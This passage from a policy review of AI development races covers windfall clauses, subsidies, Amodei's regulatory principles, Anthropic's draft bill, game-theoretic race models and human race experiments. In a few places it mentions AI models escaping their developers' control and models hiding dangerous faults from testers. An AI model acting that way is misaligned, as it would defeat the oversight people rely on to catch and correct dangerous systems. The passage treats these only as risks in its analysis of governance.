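Giving away half the winnings helps only a little, but giving away five-sixths removes the danger. The leader's expected payoff then quadruples, because a sixth of a prize it safely wins, plus donations it cares about, is worth more than a one-in-five chance of the whole prize.

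Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, and that firms usually prefer to keep it once they learn who is ahead. These results are encouraging, since agreements often fail when a firm learns that it is ahead.

Any competitor can block the clause by refusing to sign it. The clause also fails if the firms dislike the causes that would receive the money. In a two-firm race with an enmity of 0.5 and moderately varied capabilities, firms that don't yet know who is ahead will promise everything only if d is 0.4 or less. A winner with a very powerful AI might also be able to ignore the courts meant to enforce its promise.

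The model also assumes that a winner can divide the prize and hand it over. This is reasonable for profit. But if a founder wants to be first to decide how the world uses AI, or to stop a rival from deciding, a promise to donate money leaves most of that motive in place.

### Subsidies

A government could make safety cheaper by paying for developers' computing power. Jensen and colleagues modelled firms that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. More computing power for safety reduces the risk, but better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

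In an example based on their formulas, a firm has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. A subsidy lets the firm double the computing power it uses for each. If better performance makes safety only slightly harder to achieve, the chance of disaster falls to 8.5%. If it makes safety much harder to achieve, the chance rises to 13.6%, even though the firm has doubled the computing power it uses for safety. In the second case, a government that wants more safety should make computing power more expensive.

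Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising only the more careful firm often reduces safety. The less careful firm cuts more corners to keep up with its subsidised rival, and the careful firm may be unable to make up for this. The subsidy works more reliably if it is so large that nobody else can compete, because the favoured firm can then stop worrying about speed. But a subsidy that large ends the competition, and the government has to have chosen the right firm. The favoured firm might also keep hurrying if it wanted advanced AI soon for reasons other than beating rivals. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of assumptions, but did not prove that they always hold.

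Paying directly for safety research avoids some of these problems, but in Gan's model developers respond by going faster, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

### An intermediary that charges for cooperation

AI companies could save money by sharing computing power, data and some of their discoveries, but they rarely do, because rivals that want to keep secrets find such deals hard to arrange. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposed an independent intermediary that would arrange the deals and charge a fee for each one. Cooperation would speed up AI development, so the intermediary would set the fee equal to the extra damage expected from the faster development and spend it on AI safety research.

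Suppose a deal is worth 100 to two companies, and arranging it themselves would cost them 60. If the intermediary charges 40, they do better by using it, so no government has to force them to. They might later try to avoid the fee by dealing with each other directly. The intermediary could then exclude them from future deals, which would be a serious threat if those deals were valuable and frequent.

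Kapelko wants to eliminate what an earlier paper called the "Suicide Region", the conditions under which companies race to release an AI even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off. He proved that the fees would eventually eliminate it if they paid for research that improved safety without improving capability. Doubling the number of deals would shorten the time this takes by up to 29%.

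Much safety research also improves capability, as training on human feedback did. In Kapelko's simpler model, once the share of the money that ends up speeding up AI passes a critical level, no number of deals can make the plan work. In a stricter version, if any of the money speeds up AI, a large enough number of deals does more harm than good. The intermediary therefore has to choose research projects well, but there is no agreed way to measure in advance how much a project will improve capability.

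Closing the region in which developers race against their own interests would not make AI safe for everyone else. If building the AI costs 10, the losing developer gets a quarter of the AI's value, and each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the region closes when the risk of catastrophe falls to 5%. The rest of the world would still face that 5% risk.

### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's proposals for American law, published on 30 November 2026, consist mainly of minimum standards, and they apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe five principles:

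1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
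4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop a company from training or using a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

The waiting period is the most direct attempt to change the race. It would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build its successor, and no American company would fall behind another by waiting. Anthropic is testing its own waiting period of only 14 days, which Amodei describes as a first step. The difference in length also suggests how much longer a company will wait when its rivals have to wait too.

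Amodei does not think self-regulation is enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and similar initiatives, but argued that a single company could endanger the public by retreating from its voluntary commitments. In 2025, he wrote that companies might become less willing to disclose risks as their models grew more powerful. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that he wanted the law to ensure that they kept disclosing them.

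He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still be liable for harm caused by its negligence. But he disagrees with people who think liability alone is enough. The $20 billion limit on commercial insurance supports his view.

Some critics think the principles do not go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz supports the principles but expects that companies could game the required reports. He points out that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy a California law and another that it actually works from.

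### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks earlier, Politico had revealed a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could intervene. The bill would also override some state laws.

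The word "imminent" may matter more than the number of deaths. Anthropic has admitted that it often cannot tell from its own tests whether a model is dangerous, so the government would struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its competitors had. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, especially in the power it gave the government to write new rules and order emergency shutdowns. He added that someone who took safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Mowshowitz was much harsher in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it feared that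 the government could not control everyone.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. He promised to clarify the states' powers, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The November principles are closer to what the critics wanted, since they would let states go further than federal law in most areas. It is not yet clear which version Anthropic's lobbyists will push for. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

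### Whether the leaders would write the rules

Companies that help write their industry's rules may write them to suit themselves, a problem known as regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would shape the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complained that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

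In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require. Karpf thinks the evaluators are especially vulnerable. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers working beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them in banks and backs them with large fines. Amodei's November principles would add legal force, but a law would not by itself solve the problem of pay.

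A rule can help the leading companies and still make people safer. A start-up would be exempt until it approached the frontier, and in several of the race models, adding a frontier developer makes the race more dangerous. In Polborn's model, however, adding developers beyond two makes the race less dangerous, so this argument for the rule is uncertain. The more serious danger is that the leading companies will support rules that sound strict but require little.

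Facial recognition provides a precedent for this. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, describe how campaigners wanted to ban the police from using it, while several technology companies said they supported regulation. With Microsoft's support, Washington state then passed a law that made audits optional. Brennan and colleagues fear a federal AI law that requires a few disclosures and prevents states from requiring more, which they consider as harmful as having no law.

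### Whether regulators know what to require

If a common rule is wrong, every developer has to follow it anyway. If a law requires a particular test, developers will make sure their models pass it, and may neglect dangers that the test misses. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that early rules could be badly designed because people understood the risks poorly. He wanted companies to try rough safety policies and improve them quickly, as they do with their products. But he also thought that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods, so waiting for certainty is also dangerous.

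*Be It Enacted*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2025, proposed a more cautious federal law. Large developers would have to publish how they test for dangers and how they intend their models to behave, and the courts would deal with any harm. States could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. The proposal would avoid writing a mistaken standard into law, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

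### Whether one country's rules would help its rivals

President Donald Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China might catch up. The race model partly supports this worry. Suppose American law holds the leader to a safety level of 0.6, while the runner-up is in a country with no such law. With the same gap and enmity as before, the runner-up wins by choosing a level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, compared with 80% with no rule and 30% if the rule bound both.

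A rule in one country therefore makes this race safer, but the other country wins it. Whether the leader benefits overall depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.2 to 0.25. A government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster would reject the rule. The calculation also assumes that the runner-up uses its advantage to take more precautions, but it might go faster instead.

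Amodei wants to slow China down as well, by blocking shipments of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and making it harder for Chinese companies to steal American models or train on their outputs. He wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if all work stopped. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could continue working with older models. But each major new model would bring another wait, and the lead would soon disappear unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

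## Whether fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to slow a race

Even without a common rule, competitors share one reason to slow down, because the worst catastrophe would kill all of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms might carry on when all of them would rather stop.

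How far fear restrains a developer depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Several recent models make different assumptions about this and reach very different conclusions.

### Two firms that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists published in September 2026, models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster strikes, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

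For example, suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Safety research moves at half that speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10% a year if both race, or by 5% a year with no risk of disaster if both keep pace with safety research. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research, which is constant in this example.

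- Below 5% a year, both firms race, because racing gives them five extra points of growth and costs them less than that in risk.
- Between 5% and 10%, both would do better by pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. A leader that dropped to half speed against a rival that never slowed would lose ten points of growth and avoid less than ten points of risk.
- Above 10%, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

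The general boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

When the risk of disaster is 4% a year, both firms race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 33%. They accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Firms that also counted the harm to everyone else, or executives who feared for their lives, would slow down at a lower risk.

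In the middle range of risk, the race is a stag hunt. At a risk of 7% a year, racing brings a 50% chance of disaster within ten years and pacing brings none, but neither firm can get the safe outcome by slowing down alone. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. But if each expects the other to race, both will. In one of the economists' examples, a leader that slows to let a determined rival catch up earns only about 1.5% less than one that races at once, but that difference is enough to keep the leader racing.

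Starting late makes a pause harder, because AI that is already ahead of safety research stays dangerous while the firms wait. At a 7% annual risk of catastrophe, and with future profits discounted by 15% a year, two evenly matched firms will pause together only if safety research can catch up within about 20 months, and will otherwise race.

Faster safety research helps because developers have to slow down less to keep pace with it. If safety research moved at four-fifths of full speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example would fall from 5% to 2% and from 10% to 4%. Racing forever would then no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 7%.

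### When rivals cannot see each other's work

A firm can deter a rival from speeding up by threatening to race in response, but only if it would soon find out that the rival had sped up. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a firm that secretly breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before anyone responds.

In the example, if the risk is 7% a year, pacing remains an equilibrium even when firms wait nearly five years to reveal a model they have built. The longest such delay falls to about one year at 5.5% and about five months at 5.2%. Secrecy therefore does most damage when fear would barely restrain the firms even without it. With any delay, racing by both firms is also an equilibrium, however great the danger. If two firms start level and only one slows down, the other's AI is just as dangerous as before.

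The two economists suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. But the evaluators would have to report what they saw to rivals, or to somebody the rivals trusted, and companies have been reluctant to share their secrets even with evaluators.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, from July 2026, differs in two important ways. A firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from building more advanced AI, so the danger ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, fear does end the race. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival stood still. The firms will stop by the time a month of work carries a 2% risk of disaster, because each knows the other will see it stop and will then want to stop too. They may still stop later than would be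 best for them together, since each firm's progress also takes profits from the other.

The result changes if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival continues to create danger, and with a long enough delay there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With a shorter delay the race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, so both continue past the point where they should have stopped.

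Distrust, like slow news about a rival, can keep firms racing. Two rational firms will race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely, because a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. Speeding up monitoring further makes an early stop possible again.

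### Losing less by going first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) introduced the "suicide region", where competitors deploy an AI even though they expect to lose by it. Kapelko's intermediary was meant to eliminate this region. Tan's competitors are governments, but the same reasoning could apply to companies. It rests on the bleak assumption that if one competitor holds back, the other deploys its own AI with the same chance of catastrophe.

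For example, suppose deploying an AI costs 10, and the AI is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. It has an 80% chance of working safely and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 200.

- A competitor that deploys first expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18.
- A competitor that lets its rival deploy expects −0.2 × 200 = −40.

Both options are bad, but going first is better by 22. If each side loses 400 in the catastrophe, the result is −58 for going first and −80 for the other option, a difference that is still 22. The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out.

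A competitor in this example will deploy any AI worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, though it expects to gain only if the AI is worth more than (10 + 40)/0.8 = 62.5. The suicide region lies between these two values. If the loss from the catastrophe is 400, the upper value rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the region without delaying deployment.

One objection is that both sides would get zero if neither deployed, which is much better than −18. Tan replies that the competitors in his model are already in a race, whereas those in an earlier study from the research organisation RAND could choose beforehand whether to have one. That assumption may fit some races, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. In the example, holding back would become the better choice if it had more than a 55% chance of persuading the rival to hold back too. If the catastrophe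 meant a loss of 400, the chance would only need to exceed about 28%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again if the rival might also hold back.

Fear can also speed up a race when competitors distrust one another. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the government's advantage from going first grows from 22 to 42. If the loss would be 400, the advantage grows to 62. Tan calls this increase a "saviour premium". A founder who believes that only his company can be trusted with very powerful AI has the same reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as his fear of a catastrophe grows.

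Tan therefore doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten competitors into slowing down. If it only convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, the extra harm would either cancel out or add to the saviour premium. A disaster could still help if it led governments to change the payoffs, and Tan considers two ways they could do so.

One remedy is to give whoever deploys first a liability that its rival doesn't share. Tan would require competitors to put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a liability of 400 for unsafe AI would raise the value at which a competitor deploys from 12.5 to 112.5. A competitor would then deploy only when the two sides together expected to gain. But 400 is twice each side's loss from the catastrophe, and Tan concedes that no company or government could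 put up twice the losses from global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, since each 100 raises the threshold by 25.

The other option is to share the prize, as a windfall clause would. If the loser received 44% of the AI's value, the threshold would also rise to 112.5, and with an equal split nobody would gain by going first. The share has to be close to half because the loss from a catastrophe is so large compared with the AI's value.

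### The contest and the shared danger

Gan tried to measure how much of the danger in a race comes from the commercial contest and how much from each developer counting only part of the harm it might cause. His model covers the period from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize over a rival by 2.5, so arriving early helps but does not guarantee the prize.

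In his main scenario, the three developers race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for all three jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%. If the rule also raised the share of computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance would be 4.1%.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept it. He measures danger as the sum of the monthly risks.

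- The three developers together would accept a month's delay that removed 0.25%, since that is what waiting a month costs them.
- A developer choosing alone, with no contest, would require 0.75%, because two-thirds of the danger it removes would have fallen on its rivals.
- In the contest, it would require about 8.3%, because a month's delay also lowers its chance of the prize.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes one cause or both.

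| What drives the developers | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and counting only a third of their own danger | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Counting only a third of their own danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule achieves. But if Gan first makes the developers count all of their own danger, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then provides only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The order matters because undercounting the danger multiplies the effect of the contest. A developer that counts a third of the danger responds to every advantage of speed as if it were three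 times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement.

These results describe a hypothetical scenario. The 75%, the 18 months and the number of developers all come from a forecasting group's worked example. Gan also assumed that racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to cause such a race, but gives no evidence that the real contest is that strong.

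Under some assumptions, Gan finds no strength of contest that makes it an equilibrium for developers to spend half of their computing power on capability research. This happens if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. When he keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the period to 12 months or less, developers put everything except their safety share into capability research. There is also no such equilibrium if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the danger is then so small that developers would spend more than half even without a contest.

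At a 25% chance of catastrophe the model does fit, and the common rule reduces the chance to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for only 44% of the difference on average. A government deciding whether to weaken the contest or make developers pay for the danger would first need to know how large the danger was.

The common rule is also much stricter than its name suggests. Using 0.06% of computing power for capability research is close to a complete halt, and 69 months is nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. The rule is not designed to do what is best for the public, since Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone outside the three companies.

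### One developer's restraint

If only one developer in Gan's model adopts the near-halt that the common rule requires, its two rivals reduce the share they devote to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Milder restraint by one developer achieves about the same proportion of what all three would achieve together. If one developer reduces its share to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so.

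If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals might even speed up. Their response depends on how the prize compares with the value each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. In Gan's main scenario the prize is exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown by one developer has almost no effect on the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that rivals would follow a developer that could convincingly commit to going slowly, but Gan's calculation suggests that even a believable promise may not persuade them.

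Developers in his model choose one pace for the whole period, so none can offer to stay slow only while the others do. This probably makes restraint look weaker than it would be between companies that watched each other closely. Even a voluntary pledge by all three would fail in the model, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed.

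### Publishing everything

Gan found that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published all their findings on capability at once, although most people would expect publication to speed them up.

Publication removes both causes of the race. A developer cannot get ahead if its rivals receive each discovery as soon as it does, so research no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Its research also advances every developer's AI, and the danger it creates grows in step with the benefit it receives. When deciding whether to do more research, a developer then weighs the same dangers and benefits as the industry would. Evenly matched teams took the greatest risks in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, but complete publication would leave them no way to pull ahead.

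In practice, publication would be less complete. A developer would regain a head start if it delayed publication by a few months or kept some research private. Foreign rivals could use the findings without publishing their own. Gan also defines the danger as AI that escapes its developers' control, so he does not count the harm criminals could do with published methods. The result is better evidence that secrecy and head starts drive the race than that companies should publish everything immediately.

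### When two governments would both pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when it would be in two countries' interest to pause the development of superintelligence. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and some at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, a country that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but make its own AI safe. A country that races and wins has, in the model, a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

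The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win safely. The table applies the formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. In the last column, the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both sides were equally careful.

| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the gain from a safe win | Level rivals | One side well ahead |
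|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | The leader pauses and its rival races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A joint pause between evenly matched countries becomes stable when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A country will pause while its rival keeps racing only if a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, since the country still racing will probably win.

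A country that is well ahead can do more. If it pauses while its rival races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, more than half the reduction a joint pause would achieve. This helps much more than one developer's pause does in Gan's model, because here only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and the leader usually wins even with full precautions. In Gan's model, the two developers that keep racing endanger everyone whether they win or lose.

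The model also implies that holding China back could make it less willing to join a pause. A country that is further behind needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will join, because it would probably lose the race anyway and so gives up little by taking the risk. When the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%, the multiple at which its rival will join rises from 1.6 to 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people worry more about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government thinks a catastrophe would be five or ten times as bad as winning is good. Governments may also value winning more than before. According to a column in The New Indian Express, President Trump's remark "Whoever wins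 AI, wins" implies the largest possible advantage for the winner. If the loser kept 30% of the value instead of nothing, the multiples for evenly matched rivals would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

### Why the models differ, and what would have to be measured

In all these models, competitors who fully understand the danger may still race towards it. Even under the most favourable assumptions, where firms see immediately when a rival stops and trust each other to be rational, they continue until the risk outweighs the profit from going further. Shared fear therefore cannot reliably replace a common rule, though it can make firms willing to accept one.

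The models differ mostly on what happens after one competitor slows down. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so fear does nothing to slow the race. In Gan's, rivals adjust a little. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival can see the slowdown and match it, which makes lasting restraint possible if the danger is large enough. The models also differ on whether existing AI stays dangerous during a pause. If it does, waiting is risky, and competitors have to start slowing down before their systems are far ahead of safety research.

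Answers depend heavily on how much safer AI becomes with each month of delay, so better evidence on this could narrow their range. If safety research made no progress in that time, slowing down in Gan's scenario would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow development. Researchers could study this by keeping a model's capabilities fixed and recording how quickly they found and repaired its dangerous faults, although they would miss the faults that the model hid.

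The commercial value of a head start is easier to estimate. Companies release competing models at different times, so economists could check whether the companies that release first keep their customers after rivals catch up. They could then compare the results with Gan's figure, in which a year's lead multiplies the odds by 2.5. OpenAI has lost its revenue lead, but one case is not enough to reject his figure.

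Companies could also disclose how long they use a model internally before the public learns what it can do. Evaluators inside several companies could record the same dates and note how soon each company reacted to a rival's progress. This information would help show whether a secret sprint could succeed before anyone responded.

Leaders' beliefs about one another are the hardest thing to measure. An executive loses nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did, so the answers at the World Economic Forum are weak evidence. We would learn more from what a company did after a close rival visibly slowed down and gave it a chance to take the lead.

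## What experiments and other life-and-death industries show

Researchers can have paid volunteers compete in a small race, and economists can study industries in which competition has already saved lives or caused deaths. These methods are useful because nobody can order one AI company to slow down and then record what its rivals do. The races and industries don't closely resemble the contest between AI developers, but they show how people behave when being careful takes more time or money.

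### A race played in rounds

The main experiment on AI races developed from a game in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), *To regulate or not*, which studied when unsafe development spreads. As in Han's later model of rewards and fines, two developers choose in each round whether to take precautions, which require money and time. Both earn some income from the products they have built so far, and the first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and the risk rises with the share of rounds in which it skipped them.

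In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round, so the table ignores that income. It shows what each developer can expect from a prize of 100 if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. In this game, the prize is worth more the sooner it is won, so a developer that finishes in two-thirds of the time values it at 150.

| Risk of disaster if always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
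|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 | 0 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 | 0 |

At a risk of 50%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% or 80%, it is a stag hunt, so being safe is a developer's best choice only if it expects its rival to be safe too.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, the developers are better off all being safe once the risk from unsafe work exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only once that risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). At 1.5 times the speed, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe behaviour takes over even though it leaves the developers themselves worse off. This range is wider with more than two teams, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe and win.

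Below 33%, the researchers advise against regulation, since speed makes the developers richer on average, but they count only what happens to the developers.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and safe developers do much better. They do even better if customers often discover unsafe work and refuse to buy the product. An AI company is closer to a long race if it mainly wants the commercial prize, and closer to a short race if it expects to win the strategic prize within a few years.

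Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated races in which a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was less common than in the original game, and the paper suggested that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. When every developer had the same number of rivals, the results were almost the same as in the original game. The few frontier developers all compete with one another, so the original game is probably the better guide to them.

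### Volunteers in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this game on people. Between June 2024 and July 2025, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each volunteer received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

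The volunteers played in pairs, each representing a company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of ending it. Players could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who chose unsafely in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. A player who chose unsafely half the time faced half that risk.

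Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups. In the 90% group, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each if they always chose the safe one.

The rules help explain why such a high risk deterred so few people. If a race in the 90% group lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe, the other can win outright by being unsafe once, which brings only a 10% risk of a setback. That player expects about 99 points, instead of 59 for a tie. A little risk therefore greatly raises a player's expected score until the rival takes some too, and then each player needs to take a little more to stay ahead.

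Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's willingness to gamble in an earlier task would predict unsafe choices in the race. Neither prediction came true. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved, and found their most interesting results by exploring the data afterwards, which makes it more likely that those results arose by chance.

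In the strongest of these results, the odds that a player would make an unsafe choice more than doubled after a rival had just made one, enough to turn an even chance into one of about 70%. However, the researchers had planned a different analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. There, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks from the start.

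The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. The result also depends on which other factors the researchers include in the analysis.

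Paid volunteers are only a limited stand-in for companies. Every volunteer in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. A comparison group could play alone against the clock for the same prize. The volunteers also knew the exact risk and could lose only their own bonus, whereas a developer has to guess the risk and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. A follow-up could add harm to others by letting a player's setback wipe out the earnings of people who were not racing.

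Some of these differences probably make companies more careful than the volunteers, because companies answer to regulators and can lose their reputation and far more than £2. Other differences, including the size of the prize and the investors waiting for it, could make companies less careful. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how often a real developer would cut corners. The tendency to match a rival's risks is more likely to carry over, because companies also have a practical reason to keep up with a rival that gets faster.

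### Hospitals that competed on price

English hospitals provide a more realistic test, because governments have twice made them compete and researchers could count the deaths. In 1991 the government made public hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) compete for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors. These buyers could negotiate over both price and quality, but nobody published figures on each hospital's quality. Buyers mostly wanted more operations and shorter waits.

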